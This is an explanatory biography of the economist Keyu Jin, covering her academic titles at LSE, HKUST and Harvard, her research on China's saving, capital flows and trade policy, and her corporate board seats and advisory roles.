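# Keyu Jin: career, research and public role as a commentator on China

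## What is Keyu Jin's education and academic career?

Keyu Jin (金刻羽, born in Beijing in November 1982) is a Chinese economist who works on international macroeconomics and China's economy. She is a professor of finance at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), which she joined in 2025 after fifteen years at the London School of Economics (LSE). She is known more widely for *The New China Playbook*, her 2023 book for general readers about how China's economy works, and for articles, interviews and talks that explain China to Western audiences. Her father, Jin Liqun, is a former vice minister of finance of China and was the founding president of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.

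The outline of her career is easy to establish, but her titles are harder to confirm. Speaker agencies, conference organisers and HKUST itself have described the same posts differently, and some descriptions make a post sound grander or longer than it was.

### From Beijing to Harvard

Jin attended junior high school in Beijing, at the High School Affiliated to Renmin University of China, and then moved to New York for senior high school at Horace Mann, a private school. Her 2023 CV lists a bachelor's degree in economics from Harvard College in 2004, magna cum laude (with high honours), and a PhD in economics from Harvard in 2009. She won the Allyn Young Thesis Prize in Economics in 2004. Her funding in the last year of the doctorate included a fellowship on ageing and health from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, and she later studied population ageing.

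Biographies on LSE's site also list a master's degree from Harvard, which the CV omits. Both accounts can be right, since American doctoral programmes often award a master's on the way to the PhD.

Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard professor and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), supervised Jin's thesis. It is catalogued as "Essays on international trade and macroeconomic dynamics", but her CV gives the title as "Essays on Global Capital Flows, Asset Prices and Portfolio Views of External Adjustment". The catalogue is the better guide to what she submitted. The CV may give an earlier working title, since its closing words resemble the title of an article on a "portfolio view" of countries' external balances that she published with Kai Guo in the same year.

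Both titles belong to international macroeconomics, the study of how whole economies affect one another through trade, lending, exchange rates and interest rates. Much of the field starts from a piece of accounting. A country's current account, roughly its exports minus its imports plus its net income from abroad, equals its saving minus its investment:

current account = saving − investment

If a country's households, firms and government together save 45 units of income in a year and invest 40 at home, the other 5 must go abroad as loans or purchases of foreign assets. The rest of the world must then run a matching deficit. Economists call these movements capital flows. The accounting is true by definition, so researchers try to explain what it leaves open, such as why one country saves so much more than it invests and how its lending affects interest rates elsewhere.

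Jin's LSE page lists why capital flows from poor countries to rich ones as one of her research questions. Simple theory predicts the opposite, because a poor country has little capital, so an extra machine or factory there should earn more and attract savings. Her other stated interests include the effects of American monetary and fiscal policy on other economies, and a second biography hosted by LSE adds technological competition between China and the rest of the world.

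### The LSE years

Jin joined LSE's economics department in September 2009, the year she finished her doctorate. She started as a lecturer and became an associate professor in about 2017. Her courses included undergraduate macroeconomics, doctoral international macroeconomics and finance, and an executive course on the global economy.

According to Jin, while she was a lecturer she was a visiting professor at Yale from September to December 2012, on a fellowship from the Cowles Foundation, Yale's centre for economic research, and at the University of California, Berkeley, from January to May 2015. Both were short guest appointments, so a biography that presents them as equivalent to her post at LSE is misleading. By the time of her promotion she had published two articles in the *American Economic Review*, one of economics' leading journals, and had won a grant from the Economic and Social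 Research Council, the British public funder for social science, that ran from 2016 to 2019.

She also served on the editorial board of the *Review of Economic Studies*, another leading journal. Board members handle or advise on submitted papers, so a seat is a sign of standing among specialists. *Keyu Jin*, a biography on VoxChina, a website about research on the Chinese economy, lists the post without dates, but her 2023 CV does not include it.

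### Was she a "tenured professor" for fifteen years?

*About Keyu*, a page on Jin's own website, describes her as "a tenured professor at the LSE for 15 years". The same sentence appears on the HKUST Institute for Financial Research's page *Keyu Jin*, and close variants appear in the World Economic Forum's *Jin Keyu* and the Milken Institute's *Keyu Jin*. London Speaker Bureau's *Keyu Jin* gives the dates as 2009 to 2024. The repetition adds little evidence, since wording this similar probably comes from one text that each host copied.

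LSE itself describes her more narrowly, as "Dr" and as an associate professor with tenure, in both biographies on its site. These are personal staff pages, so Jin or her office may well have written them, which if anything makes the modest title stronger evidence of her rank. Her publisher, Penguin Random House, gives the same rank in *Keyu Jin*. The China-United States Exchange Foundation, a Hong Kong body, still described her as "an Associate Professor of Economics" when it reported a visit from her in April 2024 (CUSEF, 2024).

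Part of the confusion comes from differences between American and British academic titles. Americans call nearly everyone on the permanent academic ladder a professor, whether assistant, associate or full. In Britain the bare title traditionally belongs only to the top rank, and the people below it are lecturers, or in older systems senior lecturers and readers. LSE has moved towards the American names. Its *Guidelines for Review and Promotion of Assistant and Associate Professors 2024-2025* describes a ladder from assistant to associate to full professor, with lecturers on older contracts still beside it. Jin's CV lists one post under both names, as "Lecturer (Assistant Professor)". Calling her a "professor" will not badly mislead American readers, but British readers will think she held a rank that LSE's pages do not give her.

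In the United States, tenure is a permanent post that a university grants after a review of research and can end only on narrow grounds. Court (1997) recounts in *Memories of jobs for life* that British universities once widely gave academics a similar post, which lasted until retirement, and could dismiss them only for "good cause", such as serious misconduct or incapacity. The *Education Reform Act 1988* then created a body of commissioners with power to change universities' statutes so that universities could make academics redundant. Staff appointed or promoted on or after 20 November 1987 lost the old protection. This includes Jin, who had just turned five at that date. In a 2019 complaint against the British government, the University and College Union (UCU) stated that tenure "has been abolished".

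Nobody whom LSE hired in 2009 could have tenure in that older sense, then. What an LSE academic can have is an open-ended contract, and getting one is a serious hurdle. LSE's *Guidelines for Interim Review and Major Review of Lecturers 2018-19* set out the steps:

- In about the third year, a committee checks whether a new lecturer is making good progress in research and teaching.
- In about the fifth year comes Major Review. The professors in the department vote on the case, outside experts assess the research, and the committee looks for a sustained record of good peer-reviewed work, a plausible plan for the next three to five years, and good teaching.
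- A lecturer who passes gets an open-ended contract. One who fails normally gets an extra year in which to find another job.

This is close to the American "up or out" review, even if the resulting contract gives less protection. "With tenure" is a fair informal description of someone who has passed.

Jin's tenure probably began between 2013 and 2017, so that description is not fair for all fifteen years. Under LSE's 2018–19 rules, a lecturer who started in September 2009 would be reviewed in the fifth year, 2013–14, or as late as the eighth, 2016–17, with the longest ordinary deferral. The rules may have differed somewhat in Jin's time, and a department could ask for an early review. LSE could also hire a lecturer directly on an open-ended contract, but Jin came straight from her doctorate, and under the school's later guidelines people without an established record can expect both reviews.

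Her tenure may have begun before her promotion. Under the older contracts, a lecturer could pass Major Review and hold a permanent post, but remain a lecturer until a separate promotion. That may explain the odd phrase "Lecturer and Tenured Professor" in F4 Group's *Keyu Jin*, a speaker agency's biography, though carelessness would explain it as well.

On the available evidence, Jin worked at LSE for fifteen years, about eight as a lecturer and about seven as an associate professor, and had a permanent post for perhaps seven to ten of them. Some hosts introduced her as a full professor. The University of Hong Kong's Asia Global Institute, for example, called her "a professor of economics" at LSE. Hosts often overstate academic rank, and neither of her LSE biographies calls her a full professor.

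### Harvard and Hong Kong

Jin's connection with HKUST was public before she left London. In 2024 the university opened its Institute for Financial Research, with four research centres and an advisory board of nearly twenty people. About 200 officials, executives and academics attended the opening summit. HKUST reported that Jin gave a keynote speech there on the Chinese economy as a "Professor of London School of Economics". At a press session that day, she argued that politics now drives economics so much that work across disciplines is needed, as finews.asia reported in *Dr. Keyu Jin*. An earlier version of the institute's page on her listed her among its people but still gave her post as "Associate Professor of Economics, LSE". The institute therefore had her correct rank at the time and adopted the grander title only later.

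Jin left LSE in 2024. The biographies that record her departure give no reason. Some listings were not updated afterward. For example, the EconPapers page *Details about Keyu Jin* still listed LSE as her workplace in February 2026. EconPapers is an index of economics papers that relies on authors to update their own details.

Her later role at Harvard is the least certain part of the record. The organisers' biography for her 2025 appearance at MWC Barcelona, the mobile-phone industry's trade fair, *Keyu Jin*, described her as a "visiting scholar" at Harvard. By October 2025, HKUST Business Review, in *Global Economies Brace for Fundamental Change*, described her as a "visiting lecturer" at both Harvard and LSE. The Milken Institute and the World Economic Forum wrote only that she was "affiliated with HKUST and Harvard University". A visiting scholar is usually a guest researcher with no teaching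 duties, while a lecturer teaches. All of these descriptions come from event hosts or HKUST, not Harvard, so the safe reading is that she had a temporary affiliation in 2025 that overlapped with her new job. None of them indicates that she held a regular position on Harvard's faculty.

Jin became a professor in the finance department of HKUST's business school in 2025. By March of that year she was speaking for the *Center for Macro-Finance and Geo-economics*, one of the institute's four centres. The centre studies geoeconomics (the use of trade, finance and technology policy as instruments of rivalry between states) and does more conventional work on financial stability. Its programme covers how the rivalry between the United States and China affects supply chains, investment and currencies, and how shocks in either country spread to the rest of Asia. The programme also presents Hong Kong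 as neutral ground for talks between East and West. At a forum that March, Jin similarly described the city as a bridge between the two and a key node in global capital flows.

The centre's official name is the "Center for Macro-Finance and Geo-economics", which HKUST used at the launch and on the centre's page. Most of her biographies use HKUST's shorthand, "Center for Geoeconomics". London Speaker Bureau says she chairs an "Institute for Geoeconomics", which seems to confuse the centre with the institute that houses it.

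Her title there varies even within HKUST. The institute published two accounts of the March forum a week apart. *HKUST and Tsinghua University Host Summit* (2025) calls her "Chair" of the centre, while *HKUST and Tsinghua University Co-host Forum on Financial Market Development* (2025) calls her its "Director". The institute's English pages list her as a "Research Chair", which sounds like an endowed professorship, but its Chinese staff page lists the corresponding group under 中心主任, "centre director". All three titles therefore appear to refer to the job of running the centre, and none is an academic rank. Jin's rank is professor of finance. HKUST has a separate rank of chair professor, which the institute's own director holds. In October 2026 the institute's English staff page still listed the professor of finance whose details match hers under "Research Chair".

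## What has her economic research found?

Most of Jin's research is about how China's rise affects the countries that trade with it and borrow from it. In her early papers, she tries to explain why China exported its savings when standard theory implies it should have borrowed. In later papers, she studies what happens to the gains from trade when governments subsidise firms, and which trade policies serve a country best when technology is at stake. EconPapers lists thirteen journal articles under her name, but at least one of them, on reusing heritage sites in Xi'an, appears to be by someone else with the same name.

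### Why did China lend to richer countries?

In theory, capital should flow to poor countries, especially fast-growing ones. Households there can expect higher incomes later, so they should borrow now and save less, and the country should run a current account deficit. China ran small deficits around 1990 but then built up large surpluses. Economists call the failure of capital to flow towards fast-growing countries the "allocation puzzle". In *Credit Constraints and Growth in a Global Economy*, Coeurdacier, Guibaud and Jin (2015) report that the household saving rate in the late 1980s was only two or three percentage points higher in China than in the United States, but that by 2008 it was almost 30% in China and about 2.5% in the United States.

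Jin's first answer concerns what countries produce. Standard models of international lending treat each country as making a single all-purpose good. Jin (2012), in *Industrial structure and capital flows*, instead let countries trade goods that need different amounts of capital. The argument runs as follows:

1. A poor country's workforce grows, or its workers become more productive.
2. That country moves into industries that use a lot of labour, such as clothing. Its richer trading partner moves into industries that use a lot of capital, such as chemicals.
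3. The rich country now needs more machinery and buildings for each unit of output, so it invests more and draws in savings from abroad.

Jin calls this the composition effect. It competes with the standard "convergence" effect, which pulls capital towards places where workers have little of it.

Some illustrative arithmetic shows how either can win. Suppose clothing needs 1 unit of capital for each unit of yearly output and chemicals need 3. A rich country that makes 50 units of each uses 200 units of capital. If it shifts to 30 of clothing and 70 of chemicals, it needs 240, although its total output is the same. A poor country that makes the opposite shift needs only 160. If the poor country's output also grows by 10%, it needs 176, which is still less than the 200 it started with, so some of its savings can go abroad. If its output grows by more than 25%, it needs more capital than before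 and the convergence effect wins. (In Jin's model, prices and production methods adjust too.)

The composition effect therefore depends on how much industries differ in the proportions of capital and labour they use. The working-paper version, *Industrial Structure and Financial Capital Flows* (Jin, 2009), shows that the effect disappears if all industries use the same proportions. The model also assumes free and costless trade. It implies that the order of reforms matters, because a poor country that opens to trade and foreign finance together may lose capital, whereas one that opens only to trade keeps its capital at home.

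The published model produces large imbalances between rich and developing countries that broadly match the data. Jin and Nan Li later applied the same idea to business cycles. According to Jin's summary on the *Academic archive* page of her website, they found that shifts between industries can help explain why investment rises and falls together across countries.

Her next paper on capital flows, however, contains evidence against this as the main explanation. Coeurdacier and colleagues found that between 1970 and 2008 the American current account moved closely with household saving and hardly at all with investment. If the 2012 theory fully explained the flows, American deficits should have come with high American investment. The pattern in China was similar, which suggests that the cause may lie in saving.

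### What if young people cannot borrow?

The 2015 paper starts from a difference in household credit. In 2000, household debt was about 67% of a year's national output in the United States and about 4% in China. In the basic model, people live for three periods: they borrow when young, save in middle age and spend their savings in retirement. The young can borrow only up to a limit:

maximum loan = θ × (wage in middle age ÷ R)

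Here R is one plus the interest rate over the period, and θ is the share of future wages that lenders will accept as backing for a loan. A country with a low θ has few borrowers and many savers, so on its own it would have a low interest rate in the long run. As such a country grows, it becomes a larger part of the world economy and lowers the world interest rate.

Cheaper credit then leads the young to borrow more, because the same future wage supports a larger loan. It leads the middle-aged to save more, because their savings now grow more slowly and they still have to pay for retirement. The middle-aged respond this way only if they care more about steady spending over their lives than about the return on saving.

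The table shows an illustrative example calculated with the model's formulas. Each period lasts 20 years, every middle-aged worker earns 100, and the generations are equal in size. Young people can borrow against 20% of their future wages in the country with loose credit and 2% in the country with tight credit. The interest rate falls from about 4.8% to about 1.8% a year. After repaying their debts, the middle-aged save a third of what remains at the higher rate and 40% at the lower rate.

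| | Loose credit, before | Loose credit, after | Tight credit, before | Tight credit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt of the young | 7.8 | 13.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Savings of the middle-aged | 26.7 | 32.0 | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| Net wealth | 18.9 | 18.1 | 31.9 | 37.8 |

When interest rates fall in both countries, the extra borrowing slightly more than cancels the extra saving in the country with loose credit. In the country with tight credit, nearly all the extra saving remains, and the country can lend some of it abroad.

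Coeurdacier and colleagues then built a more detailed version, with realistic ages, wages and growth rates, in which China opens to world capital markets in 1988. By 2008 the Chinese household saving rate in this model rises by 5.7 percentage points and the American rate falls by about one, which accounts for about 30% of the actual divergence. The model also reproduces China's early deficits and later surpluses. When the researchers gave Chinese households the American borrowing limit, the model instead produced an initial Chinese deficit of 9% of national output, so the result depends on the difference in borrowing limits.

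Household surveys partly support the model. Between 1988 and 2008, the saving rate of young Americans fell by about 13 percentage points, while that of young Chinese people rose slightly. Middle-aged people in China and the United States alike began to save a larger share of their income, and the Chinese increase was larger by roughly 15 points. The model's main failure is that it cannot explain why elderly Chinese people also began to save much more. The researchers suspect that longer lives and rising medical bills are the reasons.

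Jin, Guibaud and Coeurdacier (2013) put the share at about 40% in a working-paper version of this paper, and Jin's website still gives that figure. The published article gives "about a third" in its abstract and about 30% in the text, and these figures are preferable.

### Other explanations of Chinese saving

A model that explains 30% of a change leaves plenty of room for other causes. Coeurdacier and colleagues list several that economists have proposed:

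- Families may save as a precaution against illness or job loss.
- Pension reforms and changes in how pay varies with age may have given workers more reason to save for retirement.
- China has more young men than young women, so parents may save to help their sons compete in the marriage market.
- Private firms may have trouble borrowing to invest, so savings go abroad for lack of uses at home.

The last of these, which focuses on companies rather than households, is disputed. Chinese companies saved 21% of national output in 2009, compared with 25% for households. Coeurdacier and colleagues reply that corporate saving rose in both rich and developing countries, so it may not explain why the two groups diverged. They regard most of the other explanations as additions to their own.

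Jin also studied one of these additional causes, the one-child limit China introduced around 1980. In *The One-Child Policy and Household Saving* (2023), Choukhmane, Coeurdacier and Jin start from the fact that many Chinese parents rely on their children for support in old age. Parents with one child can expect less support than parents with several, so they save more for themselves. They also spend more on the child's education, which raises what that child may later earn and give back. In a 2013 version, Coeurdacier, Jin and Choukhmane separated these changes in behaviour from the policy's effect on the number of people and the amount of income in each generation. They estimate that the policy accounts for at least 30% of the rise in China's aggregate saving.

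The policy's effects are hard to isolate because almost everything else in China was changing when it arrived. Families with twins provide a test, because these parents had two children under the policy by chance. If the theory is right, they should save less than parents of one child and invest less in each child's education. The researchers used the twins only to test their model after building it, and its predictions for saving and education matched the survey data well. This is good evidence that the number of children affects how much parents save and invest in each child's education, but weaker evidence for the national figure of 30%, which also depends on the rest of the model.

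This 30% can't be added to the 30% in the credit paper, which is a share of the gap that opened between Chinese and American saving rather than of the rise within China. The causes also overlap, since the credit model already includes China's ageing population. When Coeurdacier and colleagues removed the fall in Chinese population growth from that model, their results changed only modestly. But the model doesn't include children's support for their parents, the channel that matters most to the later paper's argument.

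### How do American interest rates affect other countries?

In a 2021 article, Jin and her LSE colleague Ethan Ilzetzki examined how 17 high-income and emerging economies responded to changes in US interest rates. They found that before the 1990s, when the US central bank raised rates, the dollar gained value and other economies slowed down, as textbooks predict. Since then, according to Jin's summary, higher US rates have been followed by a weaker dollar and faster growth in industrial output elsewhere.

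Central banks raise rates in response to the economy, so it is hard to separate the effects of a rate rise from those of whatever prompted it. The two economists used five different methods to separate them, so the finding is less likely to be an accident of one method. The cause is less certain. They sketch a theory in which interest rates change investors' willingness to take risks, but describe it as only a simple one.

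### Did trade help the wrong Chinese firms?

Economists usually expect trade to make an economy more efficient by moving workers and capital to more productive firms. In a widely used model by the economist Marc Melitz, only the more productive firms can afford to export. When a country opens to trade, those firms expand and the least productive ones close.

This reasoning assumes that firms pay the true cost of what they use. In *Misallocation under Trade Liberalization* (2024), Bai, Jin and Lu added taxes and subsidies that differ from firm to firm. Suppose one firm can make a machine for 100 and another for 110, but the second gets a subsidy of 15, which lowers its own cost to 95. If the foreign price is 98, the second firm exports and the lower-cost producer does not. The country has used 110 of resources to earn 98. More trade makes this worse because each extra sale adds to the subsidy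 bill.

Bai and colleagues applied the model to Chinese manufacturing data for 2005 and concluded that such losses "can potentially offset" the conventional gains from trade. Jin, Bai and Lu made stronger claims in earlier versions, putting the loss from worse allocation at 18% of welfare in a 2019 working paper and writing in another version that the losses "largely offset" the gains. The published article's abstract contains neither claim, so it is safest to say that the losses could have been large enough to cancel the usual gains, not that China lost from trade.

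Another reason for caution is that the researchers inferred each firm's distortions from a model and data on what the firm produced and used, instead of observing them directly. With this kind of method, bad data or an unusual technology can look like a subsidy or a tax. Even so, removing trade barriers while leaving large domestic distortions in place can do much less good than standard formulas suggest.

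### Should a country try to slow its rivals' innovation?

The models above take each country's technology as given. In 2025, Jin published two papers on how trade policy should work when it can change technology, and their results differ noticeably.

In *Technological rivalry and optimal dynamic policy in an open economy*, Bai, Jin and Lu (2025) treat technology as the product of research that firms pay for. They assume that private firms already do the efficient amount of research, which sets aside the usual argument for industrial policy, that firms do too little because others copy the results. They find that a government acting only for its own citizens would still want to intervene, because it can gain by changing what foreigners invent.

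It would do this by putting higher tariffs on goods in which its own country has a comparative advantage, meaning goods it makes relatively well. The United States, for example, would put high tariffs on Chinese semiconductors. Chinese chip firms would then expect fewer sales, do less research on chips and move effort into other industries. Americans would keep their lead in chips and could buy better and cheaper versions of other Chinese goods. If technology were fixed, a single tariff rate on all imports would do.

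The best policy also depends on whether a government can keep its promises, because research brings returns later and foreign firms therefore care about future tariffs and taxes. Trade policy alone is enough if the government can commit to it in advance. Otherwise, the government will also subsidise research at home, because better domestic technology changes interest rates and foreign wages in ways that make research abroad less attractive.

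In an earlier draft, Bai, Jin and Lu add a third region to the semiconductor example. If the United States and China both sell chips to the rest of the world, each raises its tariff on the other's chips. Each also taxes textiles from the rest of the world to make textiles a more attractive business for its rival.

These results explain why governments are tempted by technology wars, but they show what benefits one country rather than the world. They also assume that other governments do not respond. When the researchers allowed for retaliation in an extension, the tariffs were smaller but both sides ended up worse off. This is important when applying the paper to the United States and China, since each has responded to the other's measures.

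### What if trade spreads technology?

The other 2025 paper assumes that countries learn from what they import. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Trade Policy with International Technology Diffusion*, the working-paper version, describe the growth of a country's knowledge roughly like this:

next period's knowledge = surviving knowledge + (own inventiveness × quality of ideas in goods sold there)

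Shoppers choose the cheapest goods and ignore what local firms might learn from those goods. A government can therefore do better by favouring imports from countries with advanced technology over imports that are cheap only because wages are low. It also has a reason to let other countries learn from its exports, since better foreign technology means cheaper imports, though foreigners may then buy less from it.

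The researchers estimated the best policies for the United States and China, each acting alone, in a model of 19 large economies and the rest of the world. (Some of these economies combine neighbours, such as China and Hong Kong.) They measured changes in welfare as equivalent lasting changes in consumption.

| | Best policy for the US | Best policy for China |
|---|---|---|
| Highest import taxes | China 24%, Mexico 22% | Indonesia and neighbours 18%, India 14% |
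| Largest import subsidies | Sweden 14%, Australia 12% | Sweden 26%, Canada and Spain 13% |
| Policy towards the other | 24% tax | 6% subsidy |
| Gain to the country itself | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| Effect on the other | 0.27% loss | 0.04% gain |

The rest of the world as a group also faces taxes of 23% and 19%. The differences between the rates matter more than their levels, because a country can offset a general change in import taxes with a change in export taxes.

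China has more to learn, so it gains more, and its technology eventually improves by over 9%. Some advanced economies also benefit, because China buys more from them and later sells them better goods. The American policy leaves most other countries worse off because it raises American wages and makes American goods more expensive, so those countries import less from the United States and learn less from it.

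Even the countries that set these policies gain well under 1%, and the size of the gain depends on how easily ideas spread. Across the values that Bai and colleagues tried, the gain ranged from 0.17% to 0.25% for the United States and from 0.18% to 0.43% for China. The model again assumes that other governments do not respond. It also treats all products as equally good sources of ideas, though a country surely learns more from importing machine tools than shirts. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and leave it to later work.

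The two papers reach different results because each models only part of the problem. The first allows tariffs to redirect foreign research but leaves out the spread of ideas through trade. The second includes that spread but takes the amount of research as given. Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026) combine the two approaches in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*. They find that the US government faces a trade-off because tariffs that slow the spread of technology to China can also weaken American innovation. They also estimate that these technology effects substantially increased both the US gains and the losses of other major economies from the broad tariffs that the United States announced in April 2025.

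## Which company boards and advisory bodies has she joined?

Jin has served on the boards of at least five companies, each time as a non-executive director, a board member who oversees a company's management without being part of it. The board chooses the senior executives, sets the overall strategy and supervises the accounts and the handling of risk. The work is part-time, so one person can hold several such posts. At Richemont, the Swiss luxury group where Jin has served longest, the board usually meets five times a year for between half a day and a full day, according to Richemont's *Annual Report and Accounts 2026* (2026). Richemont limits how many such posts its directors may hold elsewhere.

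| Company | Business | Joined | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richemont | Jewellery, watches and fashion | September 2017 | Serving |
| AInnovation | AI for manufacturers | November 2021 | Serving |
| Credit Suisse | Banking | April 2022 | Left in June 2023 |
| Jardine Matheson | Asian conglomerate | January 2024 | Serving |
| Stanhope Capital | Wealth management | By January 2024 | Serving |

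Most of these dates come from *Directorate Changes*, Jardine Matheson's stock-exchange announcement of her appointment, which gives her seats at listed companies over the previous five years. Stanhope is privately owned, so the announcement mentions her seat but gives no starting date.

### Richemont

At 34, Jin joined the board of Richemont, which owns Cartier, Van Cleef & Arpels and several Swiss watchmakers. She was one of eight new directors, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *Young Chinese woman elected to Cartier owner Richemont's board*, and the company was replacing almost half its board. Chinese demand for luxury watches had collapsed over the previous few years, and Richemont had responded by buying back unsold stock, cutting jobs and replacing nearly all the heads of its brands. The collapse may explain why the company wanted an economist who studies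 China.

Jin sits on the board's compensation and nominations committees. The compensation committee prepares the proposals on directors' and senior executives' pay that go to shareholders, and approves executive directors' share awards. The nominations committee advises on who should join the board and senior management. In the year to March 2026, Jin attended all five board meetings, all four compensation committee meetings and the only nominations committee meeting. Three of the other fourteen directors missed a board meeting.

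Richemont's directors stand for election every year. In 2025 Jin received 97.62% of the votes, as the results from Richemont (2025) show, but that figure partly reflects who owns the company. A partnership run by the chairman, Johann Rupert, holds about 10% of the capital and just over half the votes. If it cast all of its roughly 544 million votes for her, her support among everyone else was:

(840.0 − 544.0) ÷ (860.5 − 544.0) = 93.5%

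On 9 September 2026, Richemont shareholders re-elected every director who stood, though the company's announcement did not name them (Richemont, 2026). Jin was evidently one of them, because Jardine Matheson's website still listed Richemont among her directorships in late November.

### Credit Suisse

Jin's time at Credit Suisse was much shorter and ended with the bank's collapse. When the bank nominated her in March 2022, its chairman, Axel Lehmann, said she would strengthen the board's focus on growth in Asia and bring it closer to China's "next generation and fintech development" (Credit Suisse, 2022). He praised the other two nominees, Mirko Bianchi and Amanda Norton, for their long experience in banking, finance and risk. The bank therefore seems to have recruited Jin for her knowledge of China, and the other two for the skills a bank in trouble most obviously needed.

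Credit Suisse was already in trouble when shareholders elected Jin to its board on 29 April 2022. She received 94.50% of the vote, compared with 97.78% for each of the other nominees. According to the results from Credit Suisse (2022), nearly 60% voted at the same meeting against "discharging" the board and senior executives for 2020. Under Swiss company law, shareholders who grant a discharge give up certain claims against directors over their conduct in that year. Shareholders did grant a discharge for 2021, but it excluded the bank's supply-chain finance funds. According to finews.asia's *Another Setback For Credit Suisse* (2022), these funds were tied to Greensill, a finance firm that had failed in March 2021. Shareholders also rejected a proposal for a special audit of those funds and of "Suisse Secrets", a leak of information about the bank's clients. All these matters arose before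 Jin joined the board.

In March 2023, less than eleven months after her election, a crisis of confidence in the bank led the Swiss government to arrange its takeover by a rival, UBS, for 3 billion francs. Shareholders of the two banks had no vote on the deal. Holders of one class of the acquired bank's bonds lost $17 billion, Fortune (2023) reported.

Credit Suisse's shareholders met for the last time on 4 April 2023. Five directors did not stand again. The other seven, including Jin, stood for a term that would last only until the merger closed, Credit Suisse (2023) explained. A live blog of the meeting, which one of its reporters reposted on the portfolio site Torial, gives the votes for each:

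| Director | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Amanda Norton | 55.94% | 43.38% |
| Axel Lehmann (chairman) | 55.67% | 43.66% |
| Clare Brady | 54.64% | 44.75% |
| Mirko Bianchi | 52.39% | 46.88% |
| **Keyu Jin** | **52.05%** | **47.35%** |
| Iris Bohnet | 51.76% | 47.63% |
| Christian Gellerstad | 50.05% | 49.35% |

Jin's support fell by more than 42 percentage points in a year, but shareholders treated her much like her colleagues. Norton, who joined the board only in July 2022, received less than four points more support than Jin. The vote therefore looks like a protest against the whole board. Much of the anger at the meeting was about bonuses, and Jin was not on the compensation committee in either year.

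Although Jin's tenure was short, she shared the board's duty to supervise management, and the bank's final attempt at restructuring took place while she was a director. Vincent Kaufmann, who runs the shareholder advisory firm Ethos, told the directors at the meeting that they and the bank's previous leaders were responsible for the "entire disaster". He was blaming the leadership as a group, and neither his criticism nor the bank's reports of the two meetings attribute any particular failure to Jin.

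### Jardine Matheson

Jin joined the board of Jardine Matheson as an independent non-executive director on 31 January 2024, seven months after leaving Credit Suisse. The group has interests in Asian property, shops, hotels and, through the Indonesian company Astra, a wide range of other businesses. "Independent" means roughly that a director has no ties to the company's managers or main owners that could sway her judgement. Three men who had spent years as executives in the group left the board that January and March, and the company said Jin's arrival would increase the board's "independence and diversity".

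She still held the seat in late November 2026, when she was the only one of the five independent directors without a place on the audit, nominations or remuneration committee. Jardine Matheson lists her strengths as knowledge of related industries, international business, and strategy. Every other director's list also includes "financial acumen" and "executive leadership". Like Credit Suisse, the company appears to value her mainly for her knowledge of the region.

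### AInnovation and Stanhope Capital

Jin joined the board of AInnovation in November 2021, about two months before the company listed its shares in Hong Kong. AInnovation sells AI software, robots and inspection equipment, mostly to Chinese manufacturers. She is one of its three independent directors, the minimum the Hong Kong exchange requires of listed companies. The investor and computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee, formerly the company's chairman, is also on the board. Jin was not on the audit committee in 2022, according to that year's annual report.

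AInnovation again listed her as a director in its half-year results of 26 August 2026. Its revenue had grown 18.6% to 829 million yuan. The company also reported its first "adjusted" profit, which leaves out some costs, but by the standard measure its shareholders still bore a loss of 65 million yuan.

Stanhope Capital manages money for wealthy clients. Jardine Matheson's *Annual Report 2025* lists Jin as an independent non-executive director of Stanhope, and its website still did in November 2026. She may have joined well before the 2024 announcement. A profile on The Org, a directory of company staff, lists her as a Stanhope director and mentions her seat at Richemont but not AInnovation or Credit Suisse. This suggests the profile was written before November 2021.

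It is doubtful that Jin holds a sixth seat, at the Hong Kong investment business Micro Connect International Finance. Zonebourse's financial-data page *Ke Yu Jin* lists her as an independent director there, but neither Richemont nor Jardine Matheson includes the role in its biography of her. Micro Connect had applied to list its shares, which would have required independent directors, but it was turning itself into a private fund by the time of its founder's *Letter to Shareholders* (2025). Jin may have agreed to join the board for a listing that never happened.

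### Public and policy bodies

Jin's advisory roles are harder to check than her company board seats. Most of the evidence comes from biographies that she or her office probably supplied, and the advisory bodies may publish little about their advisers.

Her best-documented role is in Qatar. According to Richemont's biography of her, she has been a member of the "Economic Council of the State of Qatar" since December 2023, and Jardine Matheson also lists the post. Richemont limits its directors' outside commitments, so it has a reason to keep track of them. Zonebourse identifies the council as the Supreme Council for Economic Affairs and Investment, a senior state body that oversees economic and investment policy. If that is right, the role is closer to government than "adviser" suggests, but the two companies use only the vaguer name.

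According to Jardine Matheson, Jin is also a member of the China Finance 40 Forum, a Beijing think tank where economists, financiers and officials discuss financial policy. Membership gives her contact with Chinese policymakers but is not a government post.

Her own biographies list two other roles, which neither Richemont nor Jardine Matheson mentions. One is membership of a fintech (financial technology, such as payment apps and online lending) committee at China's banking regulator. China replaced that regulator with a new body in 2023, so the committee may no longer exist in its old form. The other is membership of a panel that advises the president of the World Bank, which lends to developing countries. Members of such bodies give advice but don't decide on rules or loans.

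Her earlier work for international institutions is similarly vague. Jardine Matheson states that she "advised and consulted for" three of them:

- the World Bank;
- the IMF, which monitors economies and lends to countries in financial difficulty;
- the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the part of the US central bank that carries out its dealings in financial markets.

The Org's profile uses almost the same words, so the two probably share a source. Neither gives dates or describes the work, so it could have been anything from a long project to a few days of consulting. Credit Suisse was more specific about one of the three, calling her a former visiting scholar at the IMF.

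### Do these roles create conflicts of interest?

Several of these companies have a financial interest in the subjects Jin comments on. Richemont's sales depend partly on how much Chinese consumers spend, and Jardine Matheson has businesses in Hong Kong and mainland China. Stanhope's clients need to decide whether to invest in China.

AInnovation is the closest match to Jin's research and writing on China's technology and industrial policy. The company earns most of its revenue in China and credits "favorable national policies" with helping it grow. Some of its subsidiaries qualify for a corporate tax rate of 15% instead of the usual 25%. It also received 9.2 million yuan in government grants in the first half of 2026, mainly from local governments. That was about 1% of its revenue, so it probably has more to gain from policies that encourage factories to buy AI.

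The companies' assurances about Jin's independence do not settle the matter, because a director can judge a company's managers independently and still have a reason to avoid saying things in public that would hurt the company. Richemont's assurance concerns her ability to judge its managers. The company describes its non-executive directors as "without exception, indisputably independent in character and judgment". It points out that none of them had been one of its managers in the previous three years, and it does not count long service against them. Britain's corporate governance code, which does not apply to Richemont, treats more than nine years on a board as a possible threat to independence. Jin passed that mark in September 2026.

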